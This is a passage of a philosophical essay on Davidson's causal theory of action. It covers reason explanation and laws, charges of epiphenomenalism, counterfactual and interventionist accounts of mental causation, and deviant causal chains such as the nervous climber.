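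This is the best argument so far that "cause" contributes something of its own. Ada's attitudes and the feeble generalization would both be the same if she had pressed the buttons to show a child how they click. The explanation would then be false, so whatever makes it good must be missing in that case. But Ginet could say that the missing element is her intention to take the cube root *by* pressing the buttons. Davidson's argument counts against Hempel's attempt to use laws to distinguish Ada's reason from a reason she merely had, but not against other accounts of that difference.

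Hempel could reply that the law about Ada was too specific. Davidson agrees that it is an odd sort of law. If Dora briefly wants a ride on the fun wheel, then for a few moments there is a "law" that she will do what she believes will get her a ride, provided many other conditions hold. We all know countless laws of this kind, but together they don't amount to a science. Hempel wanted a law about everyone, and he proposed adding the premise that the agent is rational.

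Davidson objects that rationality can mean two things here, and neither works for Hempel. If it is a character trait that varies between people, we can't assume it in every explanation, because irrational people act for reasons too. We also have to know what their reasons are before we can call them bad. If it only means that the agent is rational with respect to particular beliefs and desires at a particular moment, Davidson doubts that we could ever test the law, because saying that Dora was rational in this sense seems to mean only that she acted on those beliefs and desires.

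He had tried to test something similar himself. He spent about three years on experiments with Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel to find out whether people choose as decision theory says a rational person would. He became sceptical about what the results showed, partly because people's preferences changed in the course of the questioning. He also describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who offered people two choices:

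- $400 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000;
- a one in five chance of $400, or a one in ten chance of $1,000.

Almost everyone took the certain $400 in the first choice and the one in ten chance of $1,000 in the second. Let getting nothing have a value of 0, and let u(400) and u(1,000) be the values someone places on the two sums. According to decision theory, the first choice means that u(400) is greater than ½u(1,000). The second means that ⅒u(1,000) is greater than ⅕u(400). If we multiply both sides of that by five, ½u(1,000) is greater than u(400), which contradicts the first result.

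Tversky pointed out that whether this refutes the theory depends on how we describe the outcomes. Getting nothing may be worse for someone who could have had $400 for certain than for someone who was always likely to get nothing. If so, the two choices do not involve the same outcomes, and the theory may survive. He added that unless we limit how we describe the outcomes, we can always make the choices fit the theory.

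Davidson concludes that the general claim that people act rationally adds little empirical force to an explanation, which gets its force from the particular attitudes we ascribe. If we learn that President Ford compromised on an energy bill to curry favour with the voters, we learn what to expect of Ford in other situations, but almost nothing about people in general. So it would be a mistake to look for the content of the causal claim in a law of rational action. Such a law comes close to failing the second part of the test for a substantive claim, that something could count against it.

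Davidson compares this explanation with saying that a cube of sugar dissolved in coffee because it was soluble. Though this isn't "high science", he says, it is informative because it implies that something about the cube causes it to dissolve when conditions are right. Sayre-McCord illustrates the point with the Tin Foil Man, a hollow figure that someone moves with magnets from a rooftop. If we ascribe strange enough wants and beliefs to him, we can tell a coherent story about anything he does. But nothing about him causes his movements the way the chess player's desire to win is supposed to cause her to study. A causalist who says that she studied because she wanted to win is claiming that she isn't like the Tin Foil Man, and that claim could be false.

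### Davidson's later concessions

In 1963 Davidson said that we understand explanation by cause and effect as well as any other kind. By 1987 he called reason explanations "in some sense low-grade". They explain less than the best explanations in physics, he wrote, because they depend so heavily on what things tend to cause.

He gave two grounds for this. First, a belief and a desire explain an action only if we describe them in a way that already shows they are suited to cause it. If we describe Ada's desire as a state of her brain, we can no longer see why she pressed the buttons. Second, a reason explanation gives us no reason to think that one suitable pair of attitudes caused the action rather than another pair the person may also have had. We learn from it that the woman asked her question to embarrass Bob, but not why that desire prevailed over her curiosity.

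Davidson traced both weaknesses to the lack of accurate laws. If we had such laws, we could name the attitudes and the law, and it would follow that the attitudes caused the action. Without them, he thought it essential to mention the causal relation, because someone can have the attitudes and perform the action without the attitudes explaining it. On his view, the lack of serious laws about reasons is part of why we need to talk about causes here, whereas many philosophers had argued that it shows reasons can't be causes.

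The philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal objected that naming the cause of an event does nothing to explain the event unless a law covers the two under roughly the descriptions we have used. But he was generous about what counts as a law, and accepted "Any severely dehydrated person who drinks water will improve". Davidson thought their disagreement was largely about words. He agreed that reason explanations need laws if it counts as a law that someone who wants to crush a snail tends to do what they believe will crush one. But he thought this law adds nothing for anyone who knows what a want is.

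Davidson concedes a lot to Melden here, since the generalization that links wants with actions is, as Melden thought, very nearly a matter of meaning. Davidson can concede this because he explains the action by claiming that this want caused it, not by relying on the generalization. We can't work out from the meaning of "want" that it did.

In "Could There Be a Science of Rationality?" Davidson compares the mental with sunburn. Sunburn is by definition caused by the sun. Two patches of skin could be exactly alike and only one be sunburnt, because something else had damaged the other. Davidson says that a completed physics would have no use for the concept of sunburn, partly because the concept already contains some of the explanation. He thinks that "belief", "desire" and "action" are causal concepts too. This makes beliefs and desires good at explaining actions as we ordinarily think of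 them, but it also means that such explanations will never become a branch of physics or physiology.

A concept can be useless to physics and still let us make causal claims that could turn out to be wrong. A father who tells a doctor that his daughter has sunburn is claiming that the sun inflamed her skin, even though he says nothing about what ultraviolet light does to skin cells. If the doctor finds that an allergy to her new soap caused the inflammation, the father will have to withdraw his claim.

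## Whether being a reason makes a causal difference

Suppose that wanting to embarrass Bob did cause the woman to ask her hard question. On Davidson's view, her coming to want this was also a physical event, presumably in her brain, and the strict law that covers it mentions only physical properties. Perhaps she asked because certain neurons fired at a certain rate, and it made no difference that their firing was also a desire to embarrass Bob. C2, the condition that the primary reason for an action is its cause, would still be true, since the event that was her reason caused her to ask. But that event would have caused her to ask even if it had not been a reason, and we still wouldn't know why wanting to embarrass Bob explains her question.

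Traditional epiphenomenalists hold that physical events cause mental events, but that mental events cause nothing. Davidson's critics accuse him of a newer kind of epiphenomenalism, on which mental events have effects but their mental properties play no part in producing those effects. In *An Idle Threat*, Raymont (1999) traces this idea back at least to C. D. Broad, who suggested in 1925 that an event with mental characteristics might cause others "only in virtue of its physiological characteristics". Philosophers now discuss the problem in terms of causal relevance, which is the bearing a property of a cause has on the cause's producing its effect.

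### The soprano and the glass

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) explains causal relevance with an example from Fred Dretske. A soprano sings a high note and shatters a glass. The sound has a meaning as well as a pitch, but only its acoustic properties contribute to the shattering.

Suppose the word she sang was "farewell". Her singing "farewell" and her singing the high note are one event. Since causation is extensional, her singing "farewell" caused the glass to shatter. But the glass would also have shattered if she had sung "cabbage" at the same pitch and volume, and it would probably have survived if she had sung "farewell" an octave lower. Saying that the glass broke because she sang "farewell" picks out the right event but wrongly suggests that the word made a difference. The word's meaning would be causally relevant if, for example, a listener burst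 into tears because he understood it.

The content of the woman's desire, that it is a desire to embarrass Bob, corresponds to the meaning of the sound, and the desire's neural properties correspond to its pitch. We ordinarily assume that what she wanted mattered to what she did, as the meaning mattered to the man in the third row. Davidson's critics think his view of laws implies that her question depended on the desire's neural properties rather than its content, as the breaking of the glass depended on the sound's pitch rather than its meaning.

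This would also weaken his main argument for C2. Davidson introduced causation to distinguish a reason someone acts on from one she merely has. Suppose a smug remark of Bob's made the woman want both to embarrass him and to know the answer. Suppose also that a single event in her brain was the onset of both desires. If that event caused her question, it did so however we describe it, so C2 would count both desires as causes. But she may have asked only to embarrass him. Davidson could deny that one event can be the onset of two desires, but his account of causation doesn't rule it out.

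### Honderich's fruit

Ted Honderich raised the objection in 1982 with an example about a greengrocer's scale. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument, it runs roughly as follows:

1. When someone puts a green pear on a scale, its weight is relevant to the movement of the pointer, but its colour is not.
2. The reason for this difference is that a strict law connects the weight with the reading, and no such law connects the colour with it.
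3. On Davidson's view, no strict law connects an event's mental properties with its effects.
4. So mental properties are as irrelevant to what mental events cause as the pear's colour is to the reading.

Honderich finds this conclusion unacceptable because he thinks mental events obviously have their effects *as mental*. The worry, as Law explains it in *Honderich and the Curse of Epiphenomenalism* (2006), is that on Davidson's view an event could lose all its mental properties without losing any of its power to affect the physical world. Raymont attributes the same charge to Jaegwon Kim and Ernest Sosa, and Kim argues in *The myth of non-reductive materialism* (1989) that anomalous monism makes the mental irrelevant.

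*How to be Psychologically Relevant* describes the criticism that Davidson's premises lead either to inconsistency or to epiphenomenalism. His first premise is that some mental events cause physical events or are caused by them. If this means that they do so because of their mental properties, and if only properties that appear in strict laws can be causally relevant, it contradicts his premise that there are no strict laws about the mental. If it means only that events which happen to have mental properties have physical effects, the premises are consistent, but the mental properties seem to make no causal difference.

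Honderich's argument has a weakness in its second step. No strict law connects a pear's weight with the reading on a greengrocer's scale, because the spring may jam or a customer may lean on the pan. If only properties in strict laws were causally relevant, the pear's weight would be irrelevant to the reading, and a storm's being a hurricane would be irrelevant to its flattening a town. We have more reason to reject this standard than to accept that the pear's weight makes no difference to the reading.

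The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two replies. First, we can't call a property irrelevant without saying which effect we mean, since colour is irrelevant to the reading but may catch a customer's eye. Second, Davidson can agree that an event must have physical properties of the kind found in strict laws to cause anything, without agreeing that it causes what it does *by virtue of* them. Similarly, a person can talk only if she was born, but her having been born doesn't explain her ability to talk.

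These replies defeat the argument from strict laws, but the example of the soprano doesn't depend on strict laws. We know the word didn't matter because the note would have broken the glass without it. To answer the objection, Davidson has to give some reason to think the woman's desire is different.

### Davidson's replies in "Thinking Causes"

Davidson answered his critics in "Thinking Causes", published in *Mental Causation* (Heil and Mele 1993) with responses from Kim, Sosa and Brian McLaughlin. He first rejects the question because, in his view, causation relates events, and an event does not cause things by virtue of one property or another. We mention properties when we *explain* why an event of one kind followed an event of another. So the soprano's singing caused the shattering, and we explain the shattering by describing the singing as a high note.

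Davidson prefers to speak of descriptions instead of properties. For him, an event is mental if a mental description fits it and physical if a physical one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares asking whether an event had its effect by virtue of being mental or physical with asking whether it had that effect because we described it in English or in German.

Kim, McLaughlin and Sosa responded that this misses the point. They accept that mental events cause physical events, and ask how those events could do so *as mental*. The comparison with English and German also seems wrong for the soprano. Describing her singing in German changes nothing, but the glass survives if she sings lower. Davidson can state this without mentioning properties, by saying that events that fit the description "a high note" tend to break glasses and events that fit "a singing of 'farewell'" generally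 don't. But the two descriptions still differ in this way, and we can ask which of them "a desire to embarrass Bob" resembles.

Hutto also criticises this reply, which he calls the "extension reply". He argues that only one reading of it makes anomalous monism stable, and that this prevents Davidson from solving his original problem, the mysterious connection between reasons and actions. One might think so because, if the event would have caused the woman to ask even if it had not been a reason, "her reason caused it" identifies the event without connecting its being a reason with what she did. Hutto concludes that we should stop treating reasons as causes and reason explanations as causal. But a causalist could instead look for a better account of why it matters that the event was a reason.

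Davidson's second reply appeals to supervenience. To say that mental properties supervene on physical ones is to say that two events can't differ mentally without also differing physically. In other words, if they are alike in every physical respect, they are alike in every mental respect. Many philosophers think that beauty supervenes on physical properties in this way, since a sculptor can make a statue more beautiful only by changing the marble. From supervenience, Davidson argues that mental properties make a difference to what events cause:

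1. If two events differ in their mental properties, they differ in their physical properties.
2. The physical properties of an event make a difference to what it causes.
3. So the mental properties of an event make a difference to what it causes.

A counterexample shows that this argument doesn't work. Suppose a marble statue falls off its plinth and cracks the floor. If another statue differs from it in beauty, the two must also differ physically, and physical properties matter to whether a falling statue cracks a floor. But the statue's beauty has nothing to do with the crack. The physical difference might be only a chipped nose, which would make a statue uglier without making it noticeably lighter.

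The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related criticism that Davidson gets the dependence backwards. Philosophers usually appeal to supervenience because they think physical properties explain mental ones. If two people want different things, their brains must differ, because their brains explain what they want. This gives us no reason to think that what they want explains anything in their brains.

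Davidson may also not be entitled to supervenience. If any event physically just like the woman's brain event must also be a desire to embarrass Bob, there seems to be a strict law connecting the physical with the mental, which he says cannot exist. He suggested in 1993 that the connections hold only when other things are equal. This would avoid the contradiction, but it is unclear whether such a loose connection would make the mental depend on the physical in the way he wanted.

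Davidson never argued for supervenience, though there are good reasons to believe in it. If we know that a man wants to stay dry and sees that it has begun to rain, we can predict that he will open his umbrella. Someone who knew enough physics could presumably predict the same event as a movement of matter. Such predictions regularly agree, which would be a remarkable coincidence if his wants and his brain had nothing to do with each other. But supervenience doesn't imply that his wanting to stay dry makes any difference to how his arm moves.

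### Explaining the wave and explaining the movement

Suppose a woman waves because she wants to greet a friend. Kim argues that if physics can sufficiently explain the event, there is no room for an independent explanation in terms of what she wanted. Her desire could still be relevant if it were identical with one of the physical properties that explain the event, or strictly tied to one, but anomalous monism rules out both.

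Davidson replies that the two explanations answer different questions. If we ask the woman why she raised her hand and she says that activity in her brain made her muscles contract, we will be mystified. Her answer may completely explain why her hand went up, but it doesn't explain why she *waved*. We can understand that only by learning her reason, which is what she saw in waving.

This seems right about what we want to know, but it does not show that her wanting to greet her friend made a causal difference. Mental properties also seem to explain things that they don't make reasonable. When a thirsty man decides to drink, his decision explains why a glass of water is now at his lips and not on the table. The glass's movement is not something the glass did for a reason, so the decision explains more than an action described as an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges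 that the reply does not cover such cases.

Raymont would object that critics who want reasons to make a causal difference, as well as explain actions, are asking for too much. He argues that causal relevance is just a kind of explanatory relevance. *A Nonreductivist Solution to Mental Causation* similarly attributes the whole problem to a confusion between causation and explanation.

If they are right, the woman's desire is relevant to her waving simply because it explains why she waved. The objection then no longer applies, but we also can't use "cause" to say how reasons explain actions. We are left with two separate claims, that reasons explain actions and that the events which are reasons cause them.

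The philosopher Neil Campbell accepts this separation. He holds that reasons cause actions but explain them only by showing that the agent acted rationally, a view he calls "explanatory epiphenomenalism". He argues that we roughly understand how the physical processes in a hurricane produce a catastrophe, whereas anomalous monism rules out any such understanding of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that rough connections with exceptions are enough for understanding hurricanes, and that Davidson allows such connections between minds and brains too. Still, Campbell's position is consistent, so C2 does not by itself imply that reason explanations are causal.

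### What would have happened without the desire

Ernest Lepore and Barry Loewer tried in 1987 to show that mental properties can matter even if Davidson is right about laws. On their account, the fact that an event *a* has a property F brings it about that an event *b* has a property G if four conditions hold:

1. *a* causes *b*.
2. *a* has F and *b* has G.
3. If *a* had not had F, *b* would not have had G.
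4. *a*'s having F and *b*'s having G are logically and metaphysically independent.

The third condition gives the right results for the soprano. The glass would not have shattered if her note had been lower, but it would still have shattered if the note had not meant "farewell". The woman's desire seems to be like the pitch. If the event in her had not been a desire to embarrass Bob, she would not have asked her question, at least in the ordinary case.

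The fourth condition excludes trivial dependence. If a man had not died, his wife would not have become a widow, but that follows from what "widow" means. Similarly, if the woman had not wanted to embarrass Bob, her question would not have been an attempt to embarrass him. To learn anything about causes, we have to describe what she did in a way that does not imply what her reason was, such as "asking Bob a hard question".

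This account does not require strict laws about the mind. A struck match lights only if it is dry and there is enough oxygen, but we can still be confident that a particular match would not have lit if nobody had struck it. Rough generalizations about desires can likewise support the claim that a person would not have acted as they did without a particular desire.

Critics object that the third condition is too easy to satisfy. If we imagine the woman without her desire, we probably imagine her brain as different too, and that difference may be what keeps her quiet. They say a fairer test would remove the desire but keep all the event's physical properties. She would then presumably still ask her question, so the desire seems irrelevant.

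Lepore and Loewer reply that physical properties would fail the same test. If the event had still been a desire to embarrass Bob but had involved somewhat different neurons, she would still have asked. Nobody wants to conclude that her brain was irrelevant, so Lepore and Loewer reject the test as too demanding. Louise Antony answers that the two cases differ for Davidson, because if no laws govern the mental as such, we can't say what the desire would have caused with different physical properties.

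Davidson denies only strict generalizations about desires. Antony would be right if Davidson denied them all. But Garrett (1999) argues in *Davidson on Causal Relevance* that Davidson cannot use rough laws to make mental properties causally relevant and also keep his argument for monism. That argument needs a strict law behind every cause, and if rough laws are enough for relevance, one may wonder why causation needs strict ones. Davidson could answer that events need a strict law to be cause and effect, while a property needs only a rough law to be relevant. This is consistent, but he would have to defend the strict-law requirement separately.

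Jerry Fodor thinks that Lepore and Loewer's account requires too little. He wants mental properties to be *sufficient* for their effects, meaning that someone with the right beliefs and desires will act whenever the conditions that a rough law takes for granted hold. Davidson thought he could accept this as well, though Fodor doubted that he could. Kim's worry applies to both accounts. Perhaps the woman's question depends on her desire only because her desire depends on her brain, and her brain alone causes the question. Her desire would then be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "freeloader".

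### Intervening on reasons

Hugh Elliot, an epiphenomenalist whom Raymont quotes, illustrated this kind of freeloading in 1912. Tantalus is hammering on an anvil behind a screen, and a lamp throws the shadows of the hammer and the anvil on a wall. Whenever the hammer's shadow strikes the anvil's, the audience hears a clang. They will naturally think the shadow's blow causes the sound, and it may seem true to them that there would have been no clang if the hammer's shadow had not fallen.

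They could discover their mistake by holding a hand in front of the lamp. The shadows would disappear and the clanging would go on. This is the idea behind interventionism, a theory of causation that James Woodward developed and John Campbell has applied to the mind. Roughly, one thing causes another if we could change the second by intervening on the first, provided the intervention doesn't affect the second by some other route. Stopping the hammer would remove both the shadows and the clanging, but it wouldn't show that the shadows caused the clanging, because the hammer affects the sound directly.

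People often intervene on one another's reasons. Suppose a friend whispers to the woman that Bob has just lost his job. She no longer wants to embarrass him, and she says nothing. Her silence is evidence that her desire would have made a difference, provided that the news did not silence her in some other way, for example by making her think that any question would be tactless. If she had asked anyway, that would have been some evidence that she was asking for another reason.

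Supervenience makes interventions on desires harder to interpret. We can block a shadow without touching the hammer, but we can't change what the woman wants without changing her brain. If that change always counts as another route to her action, no desire could pass the test. But by the same standard, a pebble's roundness could not help it roll, since nobody can make it square without rearranging its atoms. It seems better not to count the arrangement of the atoms as another route, because the pebble is round by virtue of that arrangement.

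This does not make every supervening property a cause. We could make the falling statue uglier by chipping its nose or painting it orange, and it would still crack the floor. The woman's desire is different, because if we removed it in any of the usual ways, she would keep quiet. So interventionists can distinguish her desire from the statue's beauty, which Davidson could not do with his argument from supervenience. Kim may still say that only her brain causes her behaviour. But he would then have to explain what causation requires beyond this kind of dependence, and why the pebble's roundness isn't causally idle too.

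We cannot always find out by intervening which of two reasons someone acted for. Suppose the woman asked her question only to embarrass Bob, but would otherwise have asked it out of curiosity. If we remove either desire, her asking depends on the other, so these tests do not show which one she acted on. When two boys throw stones at a bottle, we can tell which boy broke it by seeing whose stone reached it first. For desires, we would need to know more about what happened between the wanting and the asking, such as whether she was picturing Bob's red face when she spoke.

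Even with this gap, the interventionist version of the causal claim is stronger than "reasons explain actions". On D'Oro's non-causalist view, a reason explanation could be correct even if changing what the agent wanted would have changed nothing. An interventionist has to deny this, and we could find out in particular cases that she was wrong. Her claim also adds something to C2, because it is about the desire *as* a desire and not just about an event that was a desire. It does not require strict laws or anomalous monism.

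### Hornsby on making a difference

Jennifer Hornsby (1999), in *Anomalousness in Action*, accepts Davidson's claim that reason explanation is a kind of causal explanation but rejects his further claim that reasons are causes. This avoids the objection, because the critics can ask whether an event's being a reason made any difference to its causing the action only if reasons are events that cause actions.

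Hornsby imagines that Mary and Jane both deliberately fail to answer a question. Both think the question is stupid and favour leaving stupid questions unanswered. Mary keeps quiet because she thinks the question is stupid, but Jane keeps quiet because Jack is in the room and she never takes part in discussions when he is there. Davidson used the same difference to argue for C2, but Hornsby thinks there is no event of Mary's not answering for her reason to cause. We can still say that Mary's opinion of the question made the difference to whether she answered it, and that Jane's did not. Hornsby takes "making a difference", "being operative" and "being moved" to be causal notions.

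Yalowitz (1998), in *Causation in the Argument for Anomalous Monism*, cites an earlier paper that denies that the causal side of a reason explanation can be separated from its power to explain. He is sympathetic to this claim and connects it with Davidson's view that we can't recognize something as a reason unless it is a cause. If this is right, he thinks, critics who say that mental properties have no causal power at least need to reformulate their charge.

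Even if a reason must by definition be a cause, we can still ask whether what a person wanted had anything to do with what she did. A fatal bullet is by definition one that caused a death, but it killed because of its speed and its path through the body, not because it was fatal. Hornsby has a better answer than the appeal to definition, because she never separates the cause from the fact that someone wanted or thought something. If Mary is silent because she thinks a question is stupid, her thinking so explains her silence, and there is no further item whose other properties might have produced it instead.

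But a non-causalist may wonder what "causal" adds to this. D'Oro could agree that Mary kept quiet because she thought the question stupid, but deny that this is a causal explanation. Saying that Mary's opinion made a difference doesn't show that the explanation is causal, since a man's death also makes a difference to whether his wife is a widow, without causing her to be one. If Hornsby calls an explanation causal whenever it distinguishes acting on a reason from merely having it, then "reasons cause actions" says no more than "reasons explain actions".

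Her example suggests a way to say more. Silence does not follow from thinking a question stupid and being in favour of ignoring stupid questions in the way that widowhood follows from the husband's death and the marriage. Jane had the same opinion and attitude as Mary, and they had nothing to do with her silence. So Mary's opinion and her silence are independent in the sense of Lepore and Loewer's fourth condition. If someone had persuaded Mary that the question was good, she would have answered it, whereas Jane would still have said nothing until Jack left the room.

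## When a reason causes behaviour in the wrong way

A desire can affect what someone does without being the reason he does it. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief unnerve him so badly that they cause him to loosen his hold. He doesn't choose to let go, and he doesn't do it intentionally.

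The climber satisfies both of Davidson's conditions. He wanted to get rid of the weight and believed that loosening his hold would do it, as C1 requires, and these attitudes caused him to loosen it, as C2 requires. Yet he did not loosen his hold for that reason, or for any other. So someone can satisfy C1 and C2 without acting for a reason.

Adding that the desire must matter *as* a desire would not solve the problem. If the climber had not wanted to be rid of the weight, he would have stayed calm and kept his grip. What he wanted mattered too, since a longing for a cup of tea would not have unnerved him. An interventionist would therefore count his desire as causally relevant to the loosening of his grip, just as Mary's opinion of the question was relevant to her silence.

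Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The example does not refute C2, which Davidson offered only as a necessary condition. It even helps him against the critic who uses "cause" to mean whatever separates acting for a reason from merely having one. The climber's desire plainly caused him to loosen his hold, but on her usage it did not, so she isn't using the word as other people do.

### Failures inside and outside the agent

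Davidson gave another example in his 1976 essay on Hempel. A man wants to break a pot and believes he can do so by stamping on the floor. His stamping has no direct effect on the pot, but the noise makes a bystander swear. This offends the man so much that he swings around, knocks the pot over and breaks it. His motive for breaking the pot caused him to break it, but he broke it by accident.

In this case, everything goes to plan until after the man stamps. The stamp was supposed to break the pot but provoked a bystander instead. The climber's causal chain goes wrong earlier, between his attitudes and the movement of his hands. The pot case is also a less clear counterexample to C1 and C2. The man believed that stamping would break the pot but had no such belief about swinging around, so someone could argue that he lacked the belief that C1 requires. The climber did have the required belief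 about what he did.

Davidson took a similar case from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The gunman wanted to kill his victim and his shot led to the death, but he does not seem to have killed the victim intentionally.

Davidson spoke of internal and external causal chains, but an example from Ralf Stoecker shows that the surface of the body is not quite the right boundary. A man tries to cure his nausea by injecting himself with a substance that in fact does nothing. He is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, and this settles his stomach. The chain goes wrong inside his body, but the case is more like the pigs than the climber. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, therefore follows the philosopher John Bishop and asks whether the chain goes wrong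 before or after the basic action. A basic action is something a person does directly, such as crooking a finger, rather than by doing something else.

This boundary matters because the gunman, the pot-breaker and the man with the needle all did something on purpose. The gunman fired because he wanted to kill his victim. C1 and C2 give the right result for his firing, so we need a further condition only for the killing. The climber did nothing on purpose, so C1 and C2 give the wrong result for the only thing he did.

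Davidson was unsure whether anyone could solve the gunman's case, but he thought the problem with the climber's was "insurmountable". Keil thinks the gunman's case is harder, at least for anyone who hopes to use science to identify deviant chains. A physiologist might find something unusual in the climber's nerves, but the gunman's brain and trigger finger worked normally.

### A dilemma about "the right way"

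The obvious repair is to require that the attitudes cause the action *in the right way*. Davidson adopted this wording in "Intending" (1978), where he called the resulting account "incomplete and unsatisfactory". Moya (1998) points out in *Reason and Causation in Davidson's Theory of Action Explanation* that the phrase is hand-waving unless we can specify the right way without using the idea of acting for a reason.

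If we can't specify the right way independently, we can only describe it as the way desires cause actions when people act for reasons. On this account, someone acts for a reason when the reason causes the action in the way reasons do. This is hard to deny, but the phrase "in the right way" now covers everything Davidson wanted causation to explain about the word "because". The charge of emptiness therefore applies again, this time to the completed account rather than to C2 alone.

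If we instead describe the right way in other terms, the claim becomes definite but open to counterexamples. Someone may find a causal chain that fits the description even though the person did not act for the reason, or an ordinary action that does not fit it.

Moya hopes to avoid the dilemma. He thinks deviant chains arise because Davidson treats justifying an action and causing it as separate conditions, which an action can satisfy independently. He holds instead that a reason justifies a particular action only if the agent performs it because he sees how the content of his reasons bears on it. He compares this to drawing a conclusion because one sees that it follows from the premises. The climber's loosening his hold was not a conclusion he drew from what he wanted and believed, so his reasons did not even justify it.

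This describes what was missing, but it brings in another "because". We can change the story so that the climber sees how loosening his hold would serve his wish, and seeing this unnerves him. He then loosens his hold because he perceives the connection, but he still doesn't do it for that reason. Moya would have to say that the perception must lead to the action in the right way.

### Attempts to describe it

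It is natural to require that events follow the gunman's plan, but we have no rule for how far they can depart from it. He planned to kill with a bullet, and the pigs were not part of the plan. But Keil points out that hardly anything happens exactly as people plan it. If the gunman aims at the heart and hits the neck, he has still killed intentionally. Plans also leave most details open, as *Madame Bovary* may leave open whether Emma has a mole on her right shoulder. The gunman had no plan to avoid wild pigs, since it never occurred to him that there might be any. Keil concludes that the stampede contradicts no particular element of his plan, though we can still say that the death came about too differently from what he expected.

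Appealing to plans helps even less with the climber, because there are so few steps between wanting to loosen his hold and loosening it. Myles Brand proposed that behaviour is an action only if a mental event is its *proximate* cause, with nothing between that event and the start of the bodily process. This excludes the climber's case as Davidson describes it, because nervousness came between his attitudes and the loosening of his hold.

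Keil objects that Brand's condition excludes too much, since there is normally a gap between a mental event and the movement it leads to, and we still count the movement as intentional. Bishop doubts that the idea of a proximate cause makes any more sense than the idea of neighbouring points on a line, since there is always another point between any two. Coming between the reason and the movement is also not enough to make the nervousness a problem. Suppose a weightlifter's desire to win excites her, and she could not lift the bar without the excitement. Her excitement comes between her desire and the lift, but she still lifts the bar intentionally and in order to win.

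The difference seems to be that the weightlifter keeps control of her arms while the climber loses control of his hands. Mele therefore requires that an intention *guide* the movement. Suppose the climber forms an intention to let go now, and this intention unnerves him. His brain might never send a signal to his hands, or his fingers might start to move as he intended, which frightens him so much that his grip gives way. Mele thinks that the climber does not perform the action of dropping his partner in either case, because his intention does not guide the movement that makes his partner fall. To make this precise, Mele imagines agents whose motor system shuts down whenever anything interferes with normal guidance. Such agents could not perform a deviant action of the climber's kind, but Mele leaves open whether human beings are built this way.

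Critics reply that "guidance" and "control" are just other words for acting. Bishop says that a causal theory cannot mention exercises of control. If "the intention guided his hands" means that he moved his hands as he intended, the account is circular. Alvin Goldman had suggested leaving the details to neurophysiology, which may one day explain how wants and beliefs normally produce movements. Keil answers that neurophysiologists could not begin until we had separated the normal cases from the deviant ones, which we would have to do by asking what people did intentionally.

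This answer is weaker than it looks. People had to identify samples of water before chemists could discover what water is, but that did not make the discovery circular. An autopilot also guides a plane without performing actions of its own, by comparing the plane's course with the course someone has set and correcting the difference. We could describe an intention's guidance in the same way, with its content setting a target and the body correcting its movements to meet it. Very quick movements are harder for this proposal to explain, since a snap of the fingers may be over before the body can correct anything.

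Christopher Peacocke and Bishop proposed that the behaviour must be *sensitive* to the content of the intention, a condition that doesn't depend on correction. Behaviour is sensitive in this sense if the person would have behaved in a correspondingly different way had he intended something slightly different. If the climber had intended to open only his left hand, or to let the rope out slowly, his nerves would have loosened both hands just the same. His behaviour depends on his having some alarming intention, but not on exactly what he intends. Someone who lets go deliberately could have done it slowly or with one hand if he had intended to.

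This is the most promising of these proposals, but it seems too strict for people with little control. Suppose a paralysed woman can only blink, and only in one way. If she had intended to blink slowly, or with one eye, she would have blinked exactly as she did. Yet when she blinks to say yes, she does it intentionally. A defender could require only that she would not have blinked if she had not intended to. But if this were enough in general, the climber would also count as loosening his hold intentionally, because he would not have loosened it if he had not intended to.

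The condition may also be too weak. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, discusses an example from Scott Sehon, who rejects causalism. Godlike Martians want a man called Norm to succeed in his plans, so they always cause him to act in ways that suit his goals. Suppose they read the climber's intention and move his fingers to match it. His movements are then as sensitive to what he intends as anyone's, but many people will feel that the Martians, not the climber, let go of the rope. Sehon thinks Norm is still an agent. If Sehon is wrong, we could rule out causal chains that pass through someone else's decisions, but "decision" is one of the notions a causal theory was supposed to explain.

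Keil objects more generally that sensitivity goes beyond what Davidson means by causation. Causation is extensional for Davidson, whereas sensitivity depends on which content an intention has. That is true, but Davidson could treat sensitivity as an extra condition on *how* a reason causes an action without changing his account of causation.

### Why Davidson gave up

When Davidson called C2 only "the basic move" in 1963, he believed that someone could describe the right way without circularity. Ten years later he wrote that he despaired of spelling it out. Adding another mental step did not seem to help. If we require the climber's want and belief to make him want to loosen his hold, we can still ask how they produced this new want, and how the new want made him loosen his hold.

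Davidson also thought that a list of conditions ruling out every deviant causal chain would give us a law. We could say that whenever someone has a certain belief and desire and these conditions hold, he performs a certain intentional action. This law would not need the word "cause". Davidson wrote that "unavoidable mention of causality is a cloak for ignorance", because we appeal to causes when we have no detailed and accurate laws. But he held that there are no strict laws about beliefs and desires, so he expected the search for such conditions to fail.

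The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets this out more formally. Let M1 and M2 be the agent's belief and desire. Let M3 and P1 be the mental and physical conditions that make the causing normal, and let P2 be the behaviour. A complete account would then imply laws of the form

(M1 & M2 & M3 & P1) → P2.

Such a law would let us strictly predict physical behaviour from conditions that include mental ones. In arguing for anomalous monism, Davidson denies that we can do this.

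The argument works against a recipe for producing actions, but "in the right way" probably doesn't have to be a recipe. Water can kill people by drowning them, but also by crushing them in a wave or making a deck slippery. We can distinguish drowning from the other deaths by how the water kills, which is roughly by stopping the person from breathing, but this doesn't let us predict who will drown. Sensitivity could similarly let us distinguish acting for a reason from other cases where a desire causes behaviour, without letting us predict when desires will cause anything. Davidson's view of laws therefore gives him no reason to reject Peacocke's proposal, although the proposal may fail for other reasons.

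### A necessary condition without an analysis

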